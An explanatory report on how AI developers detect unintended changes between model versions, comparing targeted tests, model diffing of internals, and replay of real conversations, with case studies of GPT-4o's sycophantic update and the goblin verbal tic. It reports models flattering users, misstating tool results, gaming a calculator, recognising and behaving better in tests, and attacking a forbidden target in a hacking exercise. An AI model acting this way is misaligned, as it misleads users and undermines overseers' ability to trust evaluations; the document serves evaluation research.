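# Targeted Tests and Open-Ended Discovery of Unexpected Changes in AI Model Updates

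## What happens when a model is updated, and how can two versions be compared?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Companies that run chat assistants often replace the underlying model. A model update is a new version of a deployed model, with weights changed by further training. Before releasing an update, the company wants to find any unintended changes. The usual method is to run a set of tests, each written for a behaviour that somebody already had in mind. A newer family of methods, called model diffing, compares the two versions and looks for any differences, either in the text they write or in the numbers they compute while writing it. Supporters expect model diffing to find changes that nobody thought to test for. The usual objections are that its findings are noisy,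 hard to interpret and slow to produce.

### How further training changes a model

Commercial models are trained in stages, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and preference alignment trains it on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. Everything after pre-training is called post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense.

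OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It takes a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The result depends on how much each signal counts relative to the others, so adding a new signal can reduce the influence of the existing ones.

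Developers choose examples and scores rather than writing rules such as "use fewer tables" into the model. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns the score, including behaviour the developers never considered.

An update also tends to contain many changes at once. OpenAI's staff test many minor adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate that model for launch. By May 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, in about a year. The April 2025 update combined better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI later suspected that changes which had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced two intended changes to one model, more reliable facts and more focused answers, and its Chinese-language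 version lists three more: a level of detail fitted to the question, less unnecessary formatting, and correction of the user when agreeing would not help. Testing each change separately cannot establish how the combined model behaves, so the tests of the finished candidate matter most.

### The checks before release

OpenAI sorts those checks into four groups. Offline evaluations run the candidate on stored prompts and score its answers for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations work in a similar way but can block a launch. In 2025 the evaluations that could do so mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and invented facts were used more to track progress. For its most capable models the company adds tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming,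 in which people attack the model to find failures. Experienced staff also spend hours talking to each candidate, in what they call "vibe checks". In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage patterns.

Other developers publish a similar mix. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a public document that describes a model and its test results) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card covers tests required by Anthropic's safety policies, cybersecurity tests, an alignment assessment, a model welfare assessment and a largely qualitative section. In the June 2026 card for its next models, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 between two predecessors on tests of safety in coding and computer use.

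Most of these checks form a targeted evaluation suite, a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules, each written to measure a property chosen in advance. Such a test is called a regression test when a developer runs it on both versions to see whether something has got worse. Staff conversations with the model are less structured, so a tester can notice anything. A/B tests draw on real use but reduce it to a few aggregate counts.

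Regression tests can show where an update has made a model worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, compares the new ChatGPT model with the one it replaced on difficult prompts taken from real use. The share of responses that stayed within policy fell from 0.970 to 0.914 for sexual content and from 0.827 to 0.765 for gore, while the other categories showed no statistically significant difference. OpenAI added another safeguard around the model for sexual content. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such tests require only running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers.

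Anyone who writes a test chooses in advance which inputs to try and which properties of the answers to score, and either choice can hide a change. Suppose an update makes a model put its cooking advice into tables. A test without cooking questions will miss this, and so will a test that has a thousand cooking questions but scores only accuracy.

The August card reports a case in which the result depended on the inputs. In simulated conversations with adversarial users, the share of the model's messages about self-harm that complied with policy fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI's online experiment with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses on the same subject. OpenAI had built the simulated conversations around cases its existing models handled badly, so the scores were not estimates of ordinary use. But it could not explain the disparity at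 launch and promised to keep investigating.

For the choice of measure, the best illustration comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran three published tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, on successive training stages of openly documented models. One of these was Tülu 3, with eight billion weights. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pushback fell by 5.2 percentage points. Its rate of agreement with opinions the user had stated rose by 8.7 points. A score for social sycophancy, such as validating people who ask for personal advice, moved by only half a point, downwards. A developer with any one of these tests would have drawn a different conclusion about the same training. (The three tests also use different prompts, so the scoring rules cannot take all the blame.)

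Even with a wider range of inputs, researchers must still choose what to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, so nobody had to pick the topics. But they still graded the responses against 20 named categories of misbehaviour, and needed a separate automated audit to look for anything outside the list. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and this applies to all such work.

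### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for that token. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. A direction that often matches a recognisable concept is called a feature or a latent.

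The superposition hypothesis is one proposed explanation for why a single activation entry can have several meanings. According to the hypothesis, a model represents many more features than its activations have entries by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Entries can have several meanings without superposition, and feature-extraction methods can find readable features even when there is no superposition.

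The most common of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, an approximation of *h*. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

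‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it penalizes using many features at once.

Take a toy model whose activations have three entries, and a dictionary of five features. Feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is strong on medical text. Feature B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and is strong where the model agrees with the user. On some token the activation is

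(6, 11, 4) = 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

so the five strengths are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0. The middle entry, 11, mixes 8 from the medical feature with 3 from the agreement feature, and nobody could tell that from the 11 alone. The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 15λ. Without feature B the penalty would drop by 5λ, but the squared error would rise from 0 to 3² + 4² = 25, so for a small λ the autoencoder does better by keeping both.

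Now suppose that the updated model, given the same text, produces (6, 14, 8) at the same token. Two of the three raw numbers have gone up, which means little to a reader. In terms of features, the medical strength is still 10 and the agreement strength has doubled from 5 to 10. Nobody had to specify this difference in advance to find it. But the example assumes that B stands for the same thing in both models and that the features are already labeled. A real autoencoder supplies only directions and strengths, so a person or another language model has to read the passages on which a feature is strongest and propose a name.

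### Four kinds of comparison

A comparison of two model versions can be targeted, with the property chosen beforehand, or open-ended. It can use either the models' outputs or their internals. All four combinations exist, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse because the best-known internal methods are open-ended.

The August system card is a targeted comparison of outputs, with named categories and a score for each version.

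Targeted comparison of internals usually relies on a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) labels examples as sycophantic or not and fits a logistic regression to the activations, which gives a direction that separates the two groups. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies the same technique across versions of a model. It fits a probe on the unmodified model to estimate whether that model treats a statement as real, freezes the probe, and then runs it on the activations of differently fine-tuned versions to see how the readings change. Although a probe uses the model's internals, it is still a test designed in advance, because it measures only the property it was fitted to detect. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for concepts already identified,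 and sparse autoencoders for finding out which features exist.

Open-ended comparison does not require access to a model's internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a language model describe, group and summarise the differences between the answers. Among other things, they found that the newer version used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%, a change Google had not documented.

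In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) made an open-ended comparison of the internals of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which learned a million features without anyone specifying them beforehand. Between four and five thousand of these were specific to the fine-tuned model, and a similar number were specific to the base model.

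Some methods fall between comparing the text that models produce and comparing their internal computation. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. Logits carry more information than the finished text, but the model produces them at the very end of its computation.

Open-ended methods remove the need to choose a property in advance, but not the need to choose prompts. Kempf and colleagues chose their prompts, and they acknowledge that other prompts could reveal other differences. Internal methods also need input text, but they may be able to detect a change from text that does not trigger the changed behaviour. *Diff Mining* reports traces of such changes in logits, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. If activations carry these traces too, a poor choice of inputs harms an internal comparison less than a comparison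 of answers.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to software review, where engineers read what changed since the last version instead of rereading the whole program. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes the same comparison and contrasts model diffing with behavioural tests, which "require knowing what to look for". The argument is that a test written in advance detects a change only if its author chose inputs that bring the change out and a measure that registers it. Post-training can alter a model in ways its developers did not anticipate, so a new version can pass every test and still behave differently in ways that matter. Comparing the two versions' activations or learned features does not require anyone to name the change beforehand, so it can find some of what the tests miss.

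## Why do tests written in advance miss some changes?

The argument for looking beyond tests is that a test suite scores a finite number of properties, chosen because of past failures and current worries, and training can change properties that nobody listed. Two incidents at OpenAI, a 2025 update that flattered its users and a series of models in 2025 and 2026 that kept mentioning goblins, do not support this argument equally well. Rare behaviours are also difficult to catch, because a test can measure the right property and still be too small to detect the change.

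### How properties get onto the list

Even a long test suite is finite. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He also notes that features such as memory, which stores facts about each user, make the same model behave differently for different people. To test for this, testers would have to invent a range of users, and they could never cover all of them.

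A finite list of tests can miss an unwanted change even if some of the tests are broad. Users' preference between two answers, for example, depends on tone, length, accuracy and much else. But a broad score can rise because of the change a developer would want to stop, as happened with GPT-4o.

Developers choose which properties to test based on past experience. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* gives scores for harassment, extremism, hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, all long-standing concerns about chatbots. Developers tend to add new categories after a problem has occurred. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that it had not incorporated its research on emotional reliance, where users come to depend on the chatbot for support, into the tests it ran before release. By October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company had built a set of tests for emotional reliance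 as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts.

Building a suite from past problems is sensible, since a problem that occurred once may well recur. But it also means that tests for a new kind of problem are added only after it has appeared. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it relies partly on real use to find problems with changes in tone or style.

### How training moves properties that nobody scored

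The premise that training changes more than what developers reward needs the most evidence. If it were false, developers would only need to test the properties they reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain why it does not. They treat a model's possible responses as a population. Each response has a score *s* for some trait, such as how much it flatters the user, and the model's trait level *T* is the average score, weighted by how likely the model is to give each response. A training step makes some responses likelier and others less likely. Let ω be a response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be judged from the text alone, the change in the trait level is then

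Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The trait becomes more common if the responses that training favours happen to show more of it. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average trait of a population. (The full equation has a second term, for traits whose score can change while the response stays the same. It matters for traits measured in a model's activations.)

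Suppose a model answers a question in one of four ways, each with probability 0.25. Two answers are correct and two are wrong, and one of the correct answers also flatters the user. Training rewards only correctness. It raises the probability of each correct answer to 0.4 and lowers that of each wrong one to 0.1, so ω is 1.6 for the correct answers and 0.4 for the wrong ones. The rate of flattery rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and this increase equals the covariance in the equation, 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.15. Flattery increases without being rewarded because it occurred together with correctness in the answers the model already gave.

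Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the user suggested an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training updates, they measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards the wrong answer. The models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, and the covariance formula closely tracked the change. Deferring to the user had been a good way for these models to earn the reward, since a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time.

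The experiment had the correlation built into it, and the model was tiny by commercial standards. It shows that rewarding one thing can produce a large change in another, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in a real update. The theory is also limited, because reweighting can only amplify a trait that some of the model's responses already show.

Commercial models change in ways that look equally incidental. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models handle doctests, short usage examples inside Python code that double as tests. Claude Haiku 3 preserved all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again. In Rust, another programming language, three successive versions of the larger Claude Opus removed the test functions, and the next version, Opus 4.6, kept all 28. All four Opus versions could write correct Rust,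 so a test of coding ability alone would not have revealed the difference. A company whose software pipeline relied on those tests would have noticed it quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

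OpenAI came to suspect a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal was likely to push the model towards agreeing with them. Together, the new signals also weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the covariance account well, because OpenAI wanted responses that users liked, and flattering responses were overrepresented among them. Lambert adds that the company made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations.

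OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured users' approval, which was part of what had gone wrong in training. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation of sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model despite the testers' doubts.

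It is not clear that the GPT-4o episode supports this argument. Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, treats the episode as a blind spot in evaluation, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. But a blind spot may be a property that nobody has thought of, or one that people know about and have not measured, and OpenAI knew about sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in this very model "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy. Outside researchers had studied the problem for years. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI had not run the right tests and definitely should have had some for sycophancy.

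Such tests were not hard to produce. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions that the developer Tim Duffy had already published one, called syco-bench. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its own checks. On its offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was also 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

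A single targeted test might therefore have caught the April update, depending on which test it was. Scores on Yang and colleagues' three sycophancy tests moved in different directions during the same training. A test of whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure could easily have missed a model that praised people's bad plans. Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The later scores do not answer that question because they compare GPT-5 with a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI withdrew.

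The incident is thus good evidence that a test suite can omit something important, but it does little to show that nobody could have included it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that a comparison of internals could hypothetically have flagged the change, but so could a much simpler tool. A developer knows of far more possible problems than it measures, and has to guess which of them the next update will bring. A method that does not depend on this guess would be useful even if someone had already thought of every problem it found. The testers' experience also shows a weakness of open-ended checks. They noticed a difference without being told what to look for, but they could not say clearly what it was, and favorable metrics outweighed their doubts.

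### The goblins

The other incident comes closer to a change that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, and no score fell, but over several versions the habit became hard to ignore.

People noticed the change before any test detected it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The overall numbers did not look alarming, so OpenAI did not investigate further for some months.

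With GPT-5.4, staff and users saw a larger increase in mentions of goblins. A second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

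To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had wanted to encourage playful language and had unknowingly rewarded these words too.

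This did not explain why goblins also turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the tic had transferred from one setting to the other. According to OpenAI, this happens through a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely.

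Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately reproduced this kind of spread. They fine-tuned small open models on responses that always contained the word "goblin", under one fixed system prompt, and counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. Across this and three other behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models, they fine-tuned 120 models. The goblin habit spread widely when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when trained under some of the more unusual prompts. The researchers could partly predict this before any fine-tuning by measuring how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those it has with no special instructions. The correlation between this distance and how much the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt averaged 0.72 for one base model and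 0.59 for the other.

Zhao and colleagues' finding that earlier training affects how far a new habit spreads is more relevant to model updates. They measured containment by subtracting a behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under its training prompt. For goblins, this gap was 63.5 percentage points, but it shrank to 4.8 in models that had already had a round of goblin training with no system prompt. Earlier training also affected sycophancy. The researchers first taught a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. The gap for sycophancy was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. A developer who finds that a behaviour stays within one setting in today's model therefore cannot assume that it will in the next one. The goblin models learned from examples with a goblin in every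 answer, a much cruder form of training than OpenAI's reward signal, so the numbers should not be applied to ChatGPT.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. A search of its supervised fine-tuning data turned up many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to limit the mentions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the full list of subjects the instruction banned, which were goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres,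 pigeons and other animals or creatures, unless clearly relevant to the user's question.

Probably nobody would have thought to write a goblin test before November 2025, so this case supports the argument much better than GPT-4o does. Neither the harm categories in the GPT-5.5 card nor an accuracy test would have detected the habit. Once someone had identified the word, though, counting it was easy.

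A more general test might have found the word "goblin" without being given it, but that test would already be an open-ended comparison of outputs. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the situation calls for, and proposes checking whether a word appears more often than in comparable writing. A developer could run that check on every word in the vocabulary without choosing any beforehand. Someone would still need to read the results because, according to the review, frequency alone does not make something a tic. In OpenAI's investigation, for example, most of the model's uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

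The goblin habit itself mattered little, but a harmful habit could arise in the same way. A reward favoured something its designers had not noticed, and the behaviour then spread beyond the setting in which they applied the reward. A less visible habit might also have lasted longer, because people reported this one for its odd word. The possibility of finding harmful habits is important because a method that finds only harmless quirks would not be worth much to a company worried about deception or dangerous advice.

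### When a behaviour is rare

Even a test for the right property can miss a change if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of responses and a tester collects *n* of them, each independent of the others. The chance that none shows the behaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one response in 10,000 mentions a goblin, a test with 1,000 responses has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one mention. With 10,000 responses the chance is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%.

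Seeing a behaviour once does not show that it has become more common, since the old version may have done the same thing. To establish a change, the tester has to compare two rates, and this takes far more data. The following calculation is illustrative. It borrows the 175% rise from the goblin case and assumes a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 responses, so the new rate is 2.75 in 10,000. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of responses needed from each version is

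*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates *n* is about 96,000. The tester would need that many responses from the old model and as many again from the new one, and would expect to find roughly 10 goblins in the first pile and 26 in the second.

All this assumes the tester is already counting the right word. Someone who did not know which word to look for, and compared 10,000 words, would find about 500 apparent changes by chance alone at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of words, which raises the requirement to about 360,000 responses from each version. Open-ended discovery by counting therefore needs more responses than a targeted test for the same change.

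A test needs far fewer responses when the tester knows where to look. Suppose that, in both versions, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and two-thirds of the goblin mentions. The rate of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses would then have risen from about 27 to 73 in 10,000, and about 3,600 Nerdy responses from each version would have been enough to detect the increase. But a tester would have had to suspect the personality first, and OpenAI made that connection only after the larger increase with GPT-5.4.

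A test can miss a change because the change is rare or because nobody expected it, and either can be true without the other. The sycophancy in GPT-4o was an expected kind of problem and was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. Claude Haiku's treatment of doctests was unexpected, but a tester with a handful of suitable files would have seen it, because the rate went from 100% to zero. The goblins were both unexpected and, outside one personality, rare. To catch a change like that, testers would have needed both the right entry on their list and a very large sample.

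Open-ended methods that work from a fixed set of prompts may also miss important differences that are rare, according to Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*. The thousand prompts that Kempf and colleagues used to compare two Gemini models were more than enough to find the jump in the use of tables. But in the illustrative case above, a thousand responses from the new model would have had only about a 24% chance of containing even one goblin.

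Real use has no such shortage of data. If 500 million people each received just one response a week, a behaviour with a rate of 2.75 in 10,000 would appear 137,500 times a week. A single occurrence would give a user little reason for concern, but some users would see the behaviour more than once and complain. OpenAI learned about the goblins in roughly this way.

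## Can broader or more realistic tests close the gap?

When a test suite misses a change, a developer can widen the range of inputs, enlarge the samples and take prompts from real use. If these improvements caught most of what older suites missed, there would be little reason to compare models' internals. The best evidence that they can comes from OpenAI, which now replays real conversations through a new model before releasing it. Replay largely settles which inputs to test and supplies enough of them for fairly rare behaviours to appear, but a person or program still has to notice what is odd about the new model's answers.

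### What targeted tests do well

A targeted test gives a comparable number for every version, so a developer can decide in advance which score should stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra, describes regression tests on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from earlier testing periods. It also mentions an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use. An open-ended finding such as "the new model is more insistent" can't serve as a release threshold until someone decides how much insistence is too much and finds a way to measure it, which amounts to building a targeted test.

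Tests can also concentrate on situations where a harm is likely, which greatly reduces the number of responses needed to detect a change. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 produced harassing content in 24.1% of its responses to these prompts and GPT-5.1 in 29.4%. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rates were 32.0 and 70.4 in 100,000. By the approximation used above for the goblins, a tester would need about 54,000 ordinary responses from each version to detect the rise, but about 1,100 responses to the Challenging Prompts.

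Some dangerous situations are so rare in ordinary use that a random sample of chats would contain few, if any. To test Astra in one such situation, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at maximum, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

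### Rules that generate tests

Testers can also use metamorphic testing to produce thousands of test cases from a single rule. The rule states how a model's output should respond when the input changes in a known way. For example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative should keep its label when a tester adds a stray space to a review, and reverse it when the tester inserts "not" in the right place.

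*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applies this to successive versions of text classifiers. The tool transforms labeled examples in ten ways and stores the resulting pairs, so that every version gets the same inputs. It then measures how often each version satisfies the rule, using only examples whose original form both versions classify correctly. If the pass rate falls by more than a set threshold, the tool flags a regression. Developers can choose which rules should block a release.

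They tried the tool on four versions of a BERT-type classifier, a much smaller and older kind of language model than those behind chat assistants. The first update retrained the model, the second replaced it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, and the third stored the weights at lower precision. Over 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The retrained model's accuracy, for example, rose from 46.5% to 72.6% on a dataset for judging how one sentence relates logically to another. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when a space was added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%, a drop that the accuracy score did not show.

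The starting version got more than half of those examples wrong, so it is unlikely that anyone would have deployed it. Generic rules about spaces, capital letters and typing errors flagged all 16 regressions, while rules written for a particular task, such as inserting a negation, flagged none.

The same idea works for chat assistants. Yang and colleagues checked whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back, which is in effect a metamorphic rule. But someone has to suspect that pushback, or a stray space, might matter. And because each rule compares a model's answers to two related inputs, a habit that appears in both answers, like the goblins, passes the test.

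### Replaying real conversations

A developer can take test inputs from actual use instead of inventing them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced a way to do this in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues set out the details.

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate to replace it. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for types of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) that are not yet on OpenAI's list. The company adds any important finding to the list, finalises a grading prompt for every category, and has a language model grade the replies. The share of replies in a category is the forecast of how common that behaviour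 will be after release. Once GPT-5.4 is out, OpenAI grades real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, because simulating further turns in early experiments did not noticeably improve the estimates. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, traffic from outside software and anything with a file attached.

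The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. It included about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories, 11 were types of disallowed content, such as hate or advice on violent crime. The others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

This volume helps a great deal in detecting rare behaviours. OpenAI estimates that it can detect behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, far rarer than a test with a thousand prompts can reliably detect. But a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

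Real conversations are also more trustworthy than ordinary tests, because models can often recognise a test and may behave better in one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

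### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The forecasts were good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the types of disallowed content that the hard prompts also covered, there were 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay got the direction right 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because no version produced any extremist content in response to them. In the other three, the rate on the hard prompts moved in the opposite direction to the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1,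 for instance, assistance with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with replay correct 20 times out of 27 and the hard prompts 16 times.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, including the most and least accurate forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

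| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2 was a success. However, a developer relying on the same forecasts would have expected the model to encourage emotional dependence slightly less often, but the rate rose by a factor of about 2.5.

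Williams and colleagues also compared replay with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on the preregistered average score. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. These categories matter most, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on them.

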